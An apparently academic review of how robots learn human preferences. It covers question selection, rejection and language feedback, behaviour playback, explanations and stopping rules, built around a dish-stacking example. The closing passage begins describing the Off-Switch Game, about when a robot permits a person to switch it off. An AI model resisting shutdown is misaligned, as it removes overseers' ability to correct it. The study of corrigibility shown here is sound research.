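In the first in-person study, ten people taught a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once to a robot that used only information gain and once to one that used the combined rule. They did not know which was which. The robot asked eight questions per task, chosen from a pool of 100 to 200 randomly generated pairs of motions, and participants could answer "I don't know".

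On a seven-point scale, participants rated the combined questions as easier to answer (5.40 against 4.12), more revealing of what the robot had learned (5.22 against 3.12) and better focused on the uncertain parts of the task (4.97 against 3.72). All three differences had p-values below .01. Participants rated the final learned behaviour at 5.92 with the combined rule and 5.47 with information gain alone, but this difference was not significant. The options in the combined questions also moved closer to the learned behaviour as the session went on, as Proposition 1 predicts.

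Some participants said they did not know which part of a question to look at. When one motion had the right height but failed to stack the dishes, and the other stacked them but had the wrong height, they were unsure which to pick. Habibian and colleagues had expected participants to choose by the feature that mattered more to them. The researchers' working hypothesis is that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when it is meant to gather information.

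A second study, with ten new people, tested whether the revealing questions helped users judge the robot's progress. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen with the combined rule, participants recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one. They rated how well it had learned the shelf at 6.05 out of 7 and the front-or-back position at 6.60. The information-gain robot had also learned both, but participants rated it 4.50 and 4.15, near the middle of the scale.

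In the other task, participants taught the robot to stack dishes. It asked up to 12 questions, and they could stop and deploy it after any of them. The researchers considered the robot ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which took two to four questions. Participants deployed the revealing robot after about six questions. They never felt confident enough to stop the information-gain robot early, so they answered all 12 of its questions. One participant kept changing their preferences, so the researchers could not tell when that person's robot was ready.

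*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a robot that chooses its questions by information gain seems not to improve. Information gain favours options that the robot scores about equally, since it cannot predict which of them the user will pick. Once the robot has learned that its user wants the dishes both low and stacked, it might offer one low motion that fails to stack them and one high motion that stacks them. As the robot's estimate approaches the truth, the motions it shows score near zero by the user's true preferences, so the user sees little sign of what it has learned.

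The second study gives the best evidence that revealing questions have practical value, but it was small. Its significance tests treat the 20 ratings for each robot as independent, although they came from only ten people. Calculating regret also requires knowing a user's true preferences, which Habibian and colleagues say they did not have in the first study. They do not explain how they estimated these preferences in the second.

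### Seeing doubt and catching an error

Neither task tested whether people would notice that a confident robot was wrong. In the cup task, people recognised what the robot was still unsure about, and in the dish task, the robot had already learned the right behaviour when people deployed it. The questions that persuaded people to deploy a correct robot after about six rounds might also persuade some to deploy a mistaken one.

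An experiment could test this by secretly reversing a participant's first three answers about height, which would give the robot a strong false belief. The robot would then continue with revealing questions, and the researchers would count how many people notice the error before they deploy it. Many might, since a person who wants the dishes low only has to see that both options are high. But they might also assume that the robot is still experimenting, or that it will show lower motions later.

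Suppose the user does notice. After three mistaken picks, the robot's odds are 729 to 1 for "high", and it shows two motions that both stack the dishes and carry them at a height of 0.8. Because the heights are the same, the height terms cancel, as in the earlier stacking question, and the user's answer gives no evidence about height.

In the answer model that Habibian and colleagues used for their simulations, a user choosing between two equally good motions picks each one 27% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 46%. The percentages are the same for two equally bad motions, so all three permitted answers leave the odds at 729 to 1.

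The "About Equal" answer in the method of Bıyık and colleagues has the same limitation. Its probability depends only on the difference in reward, so a user would give it for two perfect motions or two terrible ones. In general, if the answer model uses only differences between the options, choosing among them cannot reveal an error they all share.

A confident robot might still vary the height a little. With a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.02, it could show motions at 0.78 and 0.82. The user who wants low prefers the first, but the gap between them is only one-fifteenth of the gap between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the softmax model, the user would pick the lower motion 54% of the time, and each such pick would multiply the odds by 1.16 instead of 9. The robot would need 45 more lower picks than higher ones to bring the odds back to even, which would take about 600 questions.

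A robot that searches for good behaviour step by step may recover more easily from a wrong belief about what the user wants. Dennler and colleagues combine information gain with an evolutionary search. The robot samples behaviours around its current best guess, groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so that the options look different. The user ranks them, and the search moves towards the favourites. For example, if every handover is too high but the user ranks the lowest one first, the next set should be a little lower, provided the options still vary visibly in height. Participants taught one robot to hand over objects and another to make expressive gestures, and preferred this method to the alternatives for finding the behaviour they wanted.

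### Letting users reject both options

A more direct remedy is to add a "both are wrong" answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, develop one for language models. A comparison of two responses shows which is better but not whether either is acceptable, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Rho and Lee let people reject every response, and fix the reward of rejection at zero:

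P(picks i) = exp(R_i) / [1 + Σ exp(R_j)]

P(rejects all) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(R_j)]

The sum runs over all the responses shown. A response with a positive reward counts as acceptable, meaning that it is more likely to be chosen than rejected when shown alone. Shared errors no longer cancel, because a low reward for every response makes rejection more likely.

For the dish robot, suppose the threshold for acceptance lies halfway between the two motions. The motion that suits the user then scores 1.1 and the other scores −1.1, which keeps the difference at 2.2. If the robot shows two high motions, a user who wants a low motion rejects both 60% of the time, while a user who wants a high one does so 14% of the time. Each rejection multiplies the odds of "low" by 4.2, so five rejections in a row would more than cancel the three mistaken picks.

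That calculation treats two nearly identical motions as two separate chances to please the user. Rho and Lee note that their formula works less well for such related options. A confident robot's revealing questions consist almost entirely of them. If the robot counts the pair as a single motion, the rejection rates are 75% and 25%. Each rejection then multiplies the odds by 3, and it takes six in a row to bring them back to even.

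Rejection also depends on the user's standards. Someone who prefers low motions but tolerates high ones might never reject a high one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements of language-model responses, lets annotators answer "Neither response is valid" only for serious failures. If both responses could be better but neither contains a critical error, annotators must still choose one. Under similar instructions, a user who found both motions too high might have to pick one anyway.

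The robot also has to learn from rejections. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset in the same series, included a similar answer, but those cases were left out of training. A robot trained this way would discard the answers that reveal shared errors. When Rho and Lee used rejections as training data, their strictest setting accepted 70% fewer unacceptable responses than the standard method in a test based on film reviews. This is evidence that a system can learn a person's threshold, but the test did not involve a robot with a confident false belief about one user.

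### Letting users say what to change

A robot can't tell from a rejection alone what was wrong. It might have carried the dishes too high or too fast, or the user might object to something the robot does not measure. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) have the robot show one motion and let the user suggest an improvement, such as moving farther from the stove.

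Their system first learns to represent both motions and phrases as lists of numbers, using pairs of motions with a description of how they differ. If φ stands for the motion the person saw and ψ for their phrase, the robot imagines an improved motion:

φ_improved = φ + ψ

The robot then updates its reward function as if the person had compared the two motions and picked the improved one. If the dish user sees a high motion and says "move lower", the robot compares that motion with an imagined lower one, so the height term no longer cancels. If the imagined motion has a height of 0.2, the phrase counts as much as picking the low motion in the original height question, and three such phrases bring odds of 729 to 1 back to even. The robot also learns from the choice of topic. Since the user could have commented on anything, height is probably what most needs to change.

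In a study with a real robot, people rated the results of this method 23.9% higher on average than those of ordinary comparisons, and the teaching was 11.3% more time-efficient. But the method needs training data that links phrases to motions, and in two simulated environments, the learned representations matched a phrase to the correct direction of change only 85% and 83% of the time. A robot that misread "lower" as "higher" would treat the correction as further evidence for its mistaken belief.

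People can also correct a robot without words. Mehta and Losey combine comparisons with physical corrections, so a user could push the arm down when both options are too high. *POLAR* (2022), a software framework for learning robot preferences, accepts suggested actions alongside comparisons and assumes each suggested action is better than the one the robot tried. It recommends treating suggestions as noisier than picks. If the dish robot expected a suggestion to be right 75% of the time, each one would multiply the odds by 3, and the user would need six to undo three mistaken picks.

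## Replaying learned behaviour and explaining it in words

In playback, a robot shows what it has learned by performing the motion it currently rates highest, and the user judges whether that motion is right instead of choosing between options. After three mistaken picks, the dish robot would carry a plate at a height of 0.8, and a user who wants the dishes low could see the problem at once. But playback exposes an error only if the error affects the motion shown.

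### One motion, many reward functions

Suppose the robot's reward function has one weight for the height of the dishes and one for extra travel, meaning how much farther the arm moves than it would on a straight, low path. The user wants the dishes low, so their true weight on height is −1. The robot has wrongly learned a weight of +0.5, which rewards holding them high. The weight on extra travel is −1 for both.

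Lifting a dish to a height of 0.8 and lowering it again adds 0.5 units of travel. If a tall vase blocks the low path, going around it at a height of 0.2 adds 0.6 units.

| Table | Motion | Height | Extra travel | Score by the user's weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Low, straight across | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Clear | High | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Vase | Low, around the vase | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
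| Vase | High, over the vase | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |

On the clear table, the low motion scores best under both sets of weights, so the robot behaves perfectly. Its preference for height is too weak to justify the extra travel of lifting the dish. With the vase there, staying low takes slightly more travel than lifting, so the robot lifts the dish over the vase. The user loses 0.5 units of reward, the difference between −0.8 and −1.3.

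A low motion over a clear table is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned the right preference, since the robot would make the same motion with any height weight below 0.83. It would go around the vase only with a weight below −0.17. The user would learn nothing more from replaying the clear-table motion ten times.

The vase does not expose every error either. If going around it added 2 units of travel, this user would rather have the dish lifted over (−1.3 against −2.2). A robot with a height weight of −3 would still go around, a mistake that would not show on the clear table or the short detour.

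### Choosing telling situations

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot could choose situations that reveal its reward function. In their example, a cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one drive the same way on an empty highway but behave differently when they have to merge near another car.

As with revealing questions, their method assumes that the person watching uses Bayes' rule to update a belief, here about the robot's weights. The robot picks the situations that most increase the probability the person gives to its actual weights. Suppose the person thinks the dish robot's height weight is equally likely to be −1 or +0.5. The clear-table motion leaves the probabilities at 50% each, while the vase motion shows which weight is correct.

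That assumes the person can tell exactly which motion is best for each set of weights. Huang and colleagues compared this exact model with several approximate ones. In the version that worked best, the person rules out a set of weights only if its best motion looks clearly different from the one they saw:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if the distance between ξ and the best motion for θ is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

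The distance is the average physical gap between the two paths, and τ is the largest gap the user doesn't notice. A user who can't see the difference between heights of 0.20 and 0.22 can't tell two reward functions apart in a situation where their paths differ by only that much.

The researchers built 21,216 simulated highway situations and recruited 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and picked which of four motions the car would make. Their score was their confidence when they were right and the negative of their confidence when they were wrong. The exact model had chosen only one example, because a perfect observer would need no more. Participants who saw the examples from the best approximate model scored significantly higher (p = 0.025).

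However, that model did not significantly beat a set of randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23), which Huang and colleagues tested with 33 more recruits. They inferred from the answers that this was probably because people who had seen the car merge behind another car, but never in front of one, tended to assume it always merged behind. These people did worse on the merge-in-front cases than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

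The researchers then tested examples that covered every type of manoeuvre with another 63 recruits. Coverage combined with the best model did better than the random situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Coverage with randomly chosen examples was not significantly better (p = 0.159).

A dish robot should play back both a short detour, where it goes around the vase, and a long one, where it lifts the dish over the vase, because a user who sees only the first may conclude that the robot never lifts dishes. The driving study measured how well people could predict the behaviour of a car whose reward function the researchers had set, but it did not test whether people notice that a robot has learned the wrong thing from them.

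### Showing failures as well as successes

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) used playback while people were still teaching. Participants steered a simulated robot across a grid to show it how to reach either of two goals. The robot inferred a reward function from these demonstrations and worked out how it would move from any starting square. It then replayed five of those paths.

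The method sorts all the possible paths into successes and failures and picks the five in the same proportions. It rounds the number of failures up, so one of the five paths shows a failure even if the robot fails from only 4% of the squares. Where the paths start also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier research in which playback improved teaching when it showed how well the robot coped across the workspace, but not significantly when it started from places the person had already taught or chosen.

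The study had 26 participants, who each gave up to ten sets of five demonstrations. One group saw playback after every set, and the other only at the end of the study. Both groups could see the percentage of squares from which the robot succeeded. Everyone in the first group reached 100%, while four people in the second had not reached it after ten sets. One participant in the second group said they gave up because the percentage wasn't changing.

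At the start and end of teaching, participants also predicted the robot's behaviour from five random squares. The table gives the average number of correct predictions.

| Prediction | With playback, start | Without, start | With playback, end | Without, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's next move | 2.31 | 1.54 | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| The goal it would reach | 3.30 | 1.90 | 4.80 | 3.90 |

All four differences between the groups were statistically significant, although a data error removed six people from the goal predictions. Yet the playback group did not rate their understanding significantly higher and were more certain only about their final goal predictions. Asking users whether they understand the robot is therefore a poor substitute for asking them to predict what it will do.

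The method depends on recognising failures. Gu and colleagues count a path as successful if it ends at any goal the person demonstrated, regardless of the route or whether the other goal would have been better. By that standard, a dish robot that stacks every plate but carries them all too high would succeed every time. The robot itself cannot label those motions as failures, because they score best under the reward function it has learned.

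### Displays, sound and touch

Playback takes time and the user's full attention. In their review of robot communication, Habibian and colleagues describe other ways for a robot to show what it has learned. A screen can highlight critical states, the points where the robot predicts that departing from its plan would greatly reduce its reward. An augmented-reality headset can draw the learned path in the room. In one comparison they cite, people made as many errors spotting faulty motions with the headset as with a screen, though they preferred the headset.

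The review recommends visual displays for continuous information, such as a planned path, and sound or touch for occasional alerts. One system uses a wristband that vibrates when the robot is unsure of its next action. Another wraps inflatable displays around the robot's arm and inflates the ones at the joint the robot is unsure how to move.

Such alerts do not help when the robot is confidently wrong. In the review's case study, the robot trains several neural networks on the same human input and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. If the input was consistently mistaken, the networks may all predict the same wrong motion, so the wristband gives no alert.

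Physical contact can reveal an error even when the robot is confident. A user who pushes the arm towards the table and feels it keep pushing back can infer that the robot has not learned the task correctly. Some robots can also answer questions about their behaviour, though the user has to think of the question. The user asks when the robot would take a particular action, and the software finds those situations and describes them using a sentence template. If asked when it lifts dishes high, the robot in the vase example could answer "when a vase is in the way", even if there is no vase on the table.

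In another study that Habibian and colleagues cite, people identified errors in a robot's behaviour more accurately from short, focused spoken explanations than from longer ones.

### Finding the feature that needs explaining

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot itself identify what the person's teaching left unclear and put it into words. The robot learns from demonstrations, but people find it hard to attend to everything at once. They may keep a cup upright while moving it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether the distance didn't matter to them or they just weren't concentrating on it.

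The method gives each feature its own assumed reliability:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂f₂(ξ) + …)

If β for height is zero, the robot learns nothing about the weight on height. The robot finds such features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because a person who attends to a feature should keep it fairly constant.

Suppose a user demonstrates the dish task five times, with heights of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 and distances from the stack of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01. The variance is 0.067 for height and 0.00025 for distance. The user seems to have neglected height, but some features vary more than others even when people are careful, so the robot needs to compare each feature's variance with a standard for that feature.

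Merker and colleagues get these standards from simulated people who attend to different combinations of features. They record the variance of each feature when the simulated person attends to it and when they ignore it. The robot then scores every possible set of neglected features:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × P(variance₁ | attended or ignored) × P(variance₂ | attended or ignored) × …

The method picks the most probable set. For example, if the user was equally likely beforehand to ignore height or attend to it, and a height variance of 0.067 is 20 times as likely when the user ignores it, the probability that the user ignored height is about 95%. Before this step, a language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, since these would also vary widely.

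The robot then names the feature in a fixed sentence saying that the robot is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it sets β high for the named feature and low for the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. The separate settings matter because a user concentrating on height may put a dish down carelessly, and the robot should not conclude that they no longer care about the stack.

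In simulations of an arm carrying coffee, ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four features. Up to five new demonstrations, focused on the features detected as neglected, then improved the learned reward more than demonstrations of randomly chosen features did. The results came close to those of a robot that knew which features the person had neglected. The exception was height above the table, where there was little to improve because attending to the other three features already produced good motions. Detection was easier than it would be with real people, because the simulated demonstrators followed the same kind of model that the researchers had used to set the standards for each feature.

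The method can also miss a consistent mistake. If a tall vase was on the table during all five demonstrations, the user might have carried the dishes at 0.79, 0.81, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.78. The variance is again 0.00025, so the robot concludes that the user was attending closely to height and wants the dishes high, and it has no reason to mention height.

### Explanation against playback

Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each participant tried three conditions, in varying order. In one, they gave new demonstrations with no guidance. In another, they first watched the robot carry out a motion based on its learned reward function. In the third, they heard a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain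 about.

Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two problems, one about distance from a person and the other about distance from a laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. On their scale, 1 is the full range of true reward among the test motions.

| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 |
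| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Playback | −0.016 |

Explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001), while playback and no guidance did not differ. Participants' reports suggest that playback did poorly because a single motion shows height, tilt and two distances at once, and people had to work out for themselves which one was wrong. After an explanation, nearly all of them said they had emphasised the named feature, but after playback they often misidentified the problem.

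From the explanation, the robot could also infer what participants were probably attending to and weight their demonstrations accordingly. The researchers used this weighting only in the explanation condition because they could not assume that people in the other conditions had focused on the right feature. Without the weighting, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). Most of the measured benefit therefore came from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations, rather than from clearly better demonstrations.

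Participants changed their demonstrations, but not always in the same direction. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some kept the mug as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to show a safe working distance. The average distance from the laptop was almost the same with an explanation as with no guidance (0.380 against 0.378 on the feature's scale), but it varied more than twice as much between people. The explanation named the feature but left out what the robot had learned about it.

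The comparison also favoured explanations because they always named the right feature. The researchers supplied that feature rather than relying on the robot's diagnosis, so the study shows the effect of a correct explanation but not how often the robot would produce one. They also don't describe choosing the playback motion to make the error easy to see, as Huang's method would.

Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred playback and two preferred no guidance. One who liked playback found it easier to teach the robot by making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

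The same researchers' follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, includes another 12-person study, this time using comparisons. Naming the neglected feature beforehand significantly improved the learned reward, made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. The researchers again supplied the correct features. In simulations where the robot had to find them itself, it sometimes flagged a feature that the person had taught well. It then discarded what it had learned about that feature and needed more answers to recover.

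Focusing on one feature also hides how the person weighs it against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined if the simulated person kept attending only to that feature. The dish user might show that they want the dishes kept low, but not how long a detour they would accept for this.

### What to show, say and ask

For playback, the dish robot needs situations that could expose errors even in beliefs it holds with high confidence. It could reverse the sign of each learned weight and search for a table layout where the best motion changes. For the height weight of +0.5, the search would reject the clear table and select the one with the vase. The search does not use the robot's confidence, so it works even at odds of 729 to 1. None of these studies tested such a search, and it would still need to include examples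 of both going around and lifting over, which Huang's participants lacked.

The robot should state its conclusions as well as its doubts, including which way it thinks each preference goes. "I lift dishes over a vase instead of going around it" is more informative than "I am uncertain about height", and a robot can say it even when it is confident. The robot can go through every feature if there are only a few. Otherwise, it could start with those where a mistake would most reduce the user's reward.

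It should then ask the user to confirm each conclusion separately, such as whether it should lift dishes over the vase. A "no" is evidence about height, unlike a choice between two high motions. If users answer such questions as reliably as the original ones, three "no" answers in a row undo three mistaken picks. When the robot is unsure about a feature, Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether that feature matters to the user before requesting new demonstrations.

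A user's confirmation is weaker evidence of what they want if they are just going along with the robot. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on explanations, and Habibian and colleagues report that robots that communicate what they have learned generally gain people's trust, which is a drawback when the robot is wrong. The robot could therefore ask how the user wants a dish carried past the vase before revealing its plan. It should also ask whether anything else on the table affects how high it should carry the dish, in case it lacks a feature for that.

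## Deciding when to stop asking and when to accept correction

Every question, playback or explanation takes the user's time, so the robot eventually has to stop learning and start work. In the dish-stacking study by Habibian and colleagues, people decided when the robot was ready. A robot that makes this decision itself can stop when its conclusions no longer change, when another answer would not be worth the user's time, when it correctly predicts answers it has not learned from, or when it calculates that any remaining error would make little difference to the user. Under any of these rules, the robot will sometimes stop too early, and the consequences then depend on whether it accepts correction from the user.

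### Stopping on the robot's own belief

The simplest rule is to stop at convergence. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) tests a version in which the robot stops once its preferred behaviour has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The dish robot prefers the low motion after one low pick, and two more do not change that. If it requires two rounds without a change, it stops after three answers.

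Bıyık and colleagues weigh the value of the next question against its cost. Their robot stops if, even for the best available question,

information gain − cost < 0

The penalty for asking a question can reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. If the penalty is 0.01 bits for every question, the dish robot stops asking after three low picks, because the next height question is worth only 0.0035 bits.

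They also offer a proof that this is the best time to stop. In a series of questions fixed in advance, a later question adds no more on average than it would have if asked first, so if no single question is worth its cost, no series is either. But a robot that can decide after each answer whether to continue may do better. Suppose each question costs 0.25 bits and the robot is 90% sure of "low". The next question is worth 0.21 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. If it asked anyway, there would be an 18% chance of a high pick, which would return the odds to even and make a further question worth 0.53 bits. Asking once, and again only after a high pick, gains 0.307 bits on average, which is more than the average cost of 0.295 bits.

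That flaw matters much less than the rule's dependence on the robot's belief. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated users and found that it stopped the questions when total gain minus cost was close to its maximum, but the gain was the robot's own estimate. They also set the cost using the point at which the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot observe.

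With a penalty of 0.01 bits, the dish robot stops asking once one motion leads the other by three picks, and it then always reports 99.86% confidence. The table shows how often it is wrong for users with different error rates.

| Actual share of wrong answers | Average number of questions before stopping | Robots that stop with the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 0.14% |
| 30% | 6.4 | 7.3% |
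| 50% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 60% | 8.1 | 77% |

A robot that stops asking once one motion is three picks ahead will eventually stop even if the user answers at random, and it will be as confident as it would be with a careful user. A rule that stops when the robot's conclusion converges has the same weakness, because the robot can converge just as stably on a wrong conclusion.

### Checking against held-out answers

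The robot can instead set some answers aside and stop asking only when it predicts them correctly. This tests its belief against evidence that did not shape it. Suppose three mistaken answers have convinced the robot that the user wants the dishes high, and the user then answers two held-out questions with the usual 10% error rate. The robot predicts both answers correctly only if the user gets both wrong, which happens 1% of the time.

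The check works less well when the user makes the same mistake throughout. If they misread height questions 60% of the time, a robot that wrongly believes "high" passes two held-out questions 36% of the time, while one that correctly believes "low" passes 16% of the time. Held-out answers from before the user changed their mind don't help either, since they agree with the outdated belief. The robot also has fewer answers to learn from, because it sets some aside for the check.

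### Bounding the probable regret

Trinh and colleagues base the decision on what the user stands to lose. Their robot learns from demonstrations, in which a person shows the right action for a given situation. The robot forms its belief with Bayes' rule, using a softmax answer model:

P(demonstrations | R) = product over demonstrations of exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b))

Here, s is the situation, a is the action the person showed, and the sum runs over every action b they could have shown. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward under R from taking action a and then acting as well as possible.

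The robot then needs a measure of regret that does not depend on the scale of the rewards . Trinh and colleagues divide by the loss from acting at random:

regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is the expected total reward under R for the best possible behaviour, the robot's behaviour or random behaviour. A regret of 0 means that the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means that it does no better than chance. The user chooses an acceptable regret ε (epsilon) and a confidence level α (alpha), and the robot stops when

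P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α

The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it draws many candidates from its belief and calculates the regret of its current behaviour under each. It sorts these values from lowest to highest. With 1,000 candidates and α at 95%, the 950th value is a rough estimate of the bound on its regret. Random sampling could make that estimate too low, so the robot uses roughly the 961st value instead, which gives it 95% confidence that it has not underestimated the bound. The robot stops asking if this value is at most ε.

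Suppose the dish robot can only carry dishes low or high. Always choosing the wrong one has a regret of 2, since it loses twice as much as choosing at random. After one low pick, the robot is 90% sure, so about 100 of the 1,000 candidates have a regret of 2 and the 961st value is 2. After a second low pick, only about 12 candidates have a regret of 2, so the 961st value is 0 and the robot stops asking.

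### How the bound compares with simpler rules

Trinh and colleagues compared the three rules in four simulated tasks: crossing a grid, driving, landing a spacecraft, and moving towards a goal while avoiding lava. The simulated demonstrators always showed the best action. The researchers gave each rule an F1 score, which is 1 if the robot declares itself ready exactly when its regret is below the threshold. The score falls when the robot stops too early (a false positive) or keeps asking although it is good enough (a false negative).

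In the grid and driving tasks, the regret bound had an F1 close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule, though its F1 was not significantly higher. Its F1 was significantly higher than that of the convergence rule, which stopped early, often while the learned behaviour was still poor. The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the regret bound in the grid and driving tasks (a median difference of 12%) but more in the other two tasks.

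The bound is also far more practical than older guarantees that did not use a belief over reward functions. For the grid task, the older guarantees would have required at least 64,963 demonstrations to ensure a regret of 0.5.

The false-positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were deliberately wrong, and accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. So the rule tolerates a moderate number of wrong demonstrations, but accuracy alone doesn't show that its mistakes shift towards stopping too early.

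Eleven people then taught simulated robots the grid and driving tasks with each rule, without knowing which rule was in use. After the robot signalled that it was ready, they rated how well its behaviour matched what they had intended, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Regret bound | Convergence | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of situations demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of situations demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
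| Rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The bound significantly reduced the number of demonstrations in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not significant. On average, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were not the best available. These results suggest that the bound saves people effort without making the outcome noticeably worse. They don't include the rate of false positives with real teachers, which matters most for overconfidence.

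### Why the bound depends on the answer model

If the two picks that led the dish robot to stop asking were both mistakes, its bound would still be 0, but its true regret would be 2. The robot calculates the bound from candidates drawn from its own belief, and β determines how quickly that belief narrows. If the robot assumed a 30% error rate, about 73 of the 1,000 candidates would still have a regret of 2 after three agreeing picks. The 961st value would then be 2, so the robot would ask a fourth question.

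Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before teaching, in which the robot estimates how reliable the person is and sets β accordingly. Like learning β during teaching, this would help with careless users but not with consistent misreadings or missing features. Their method assumes that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features.

The regret bound does have one clear advantage over information gain, because it ignores uncertainty that makes no difference to the user. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) applies the same idea to choosing questions. The robot favours questions whose answers should leave the plausible reward functions as similar as possible in the behaviour they imply, for example in how they rank motions. Once they all imply the same behaviour, further questions no longer help.

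However, the agreement depends on which situations the robot considers. A robot that considered only clear tables might stop asking and later lift a dish over the vase. Ellis and colleagues therefore advise comparing reward functions on motions from the setting where the robot will work, and the same precaution applies to the regret bound.

### Giving the robot a test

Under all these rules, the robot judges itself by its own belief or by answers from the same teaching session. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. A robot passes if its behaviour loses at most ε under the person's reward function in every situation. The tester only needs to learn whether the robot's reward function leads to acceptable behaviour, not the whole function.

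The robot might, for example, have to choose between pairs of motions. Each correct choice places a limit on its weights:

θ_robot · [f(better motion) − f(worse motion)] > 0

In the vase example, if the robot gives extra travel the same weight as the user does, −1, the correct answers limit the weight it gives height as follows.

| Table | Correct choice | Height weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
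| Clear | Low, straight across | Below 0.83 |
| Vase, short detour | Low, around the vase | Below −0.17 |
| Vase, long detour (2 units) | High, over the vase | Above −2.5 |

The robot with a weight of +0.5 on height fails on the short detour, and the one with a weight of −3 fails on the long detour. Any robot that gets both detours right must also stay low on the clear table, whatever its weight on travel, so the clear-table question is redundant. Brown and colleagues remove such questions automatically.

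A simple grid task needed only two questions. In a driving simulation, one six-question test built from simulated people's preferences classified every robot correctly, but a pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. The lower accuracy with real people matters for the dish robot, because its user can't write down their weights and has to supply the correct answers by comparing motions.

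If the same mistaken choices are used both to train the robot and as the answer key for its test, a mistaken robot will pass. The answer key should therefore come from new answers, preferably given in a different form, such as judging a playback. Even then, if the user gets each of the two detour questions wrong 10% of the time, a correct robot fails 19% of the time, and the robot with a height weight of +0.5 passes 9% of the time.

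The guarantee also requires the robot to act consistently on a reward function that uses the same features as the person's. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can rule out the possibility that a robot behaves well only by luck.

### When to ask again

A robot's model of human preferences that passes a test may be wrong a few months later. The errors described so far suggest several triggers for asking people again after deployment.

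| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The user intervenes | They push the arm down | Ask what was wrong before drawing a conclusion about height |
| Circumstances change | They mention new plates | Lower the confidence about height and ask again |
| The situation is new | A vase appears for the first time | Recalculate the regret bound for this table |
| Time passes | Nobody has answered a height question for months | Ask one |
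| A check is due | It is the first of the month | Play back a telling situation, however confident the robot is |

If a robot assumes that a person's preference can change, it becomes less sure of that preference over time and can need to ask again. Suppose it is 99.86% sure the preference is "low" and assumes a 2% chance each month that the preference has flipped. Without new answers, its confidence falls to about 96% after two months and 94% after three. If it requires 95% confidence, it has to ask again at three months.

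Only the scheduled check works regardless of what the robot believes. If the robot is wrong and the user judges the playback correctly 90% of the time, each check has a 90% chance of exposing the error. But the user will also reject a correct motion 10% of the time, so a single rejection should prompt more questions, not an immediate reversal. These triggers are a proposal, and their thresholds would need testing with real users.

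### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

If none of these triggers catches an error in time, the user may still be able to stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot would allow this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. It wants to maximise the person's reward, but isn't sure how much reward the action would bring. If U is that reward, and being switched off is worth 0, the value of waiting is

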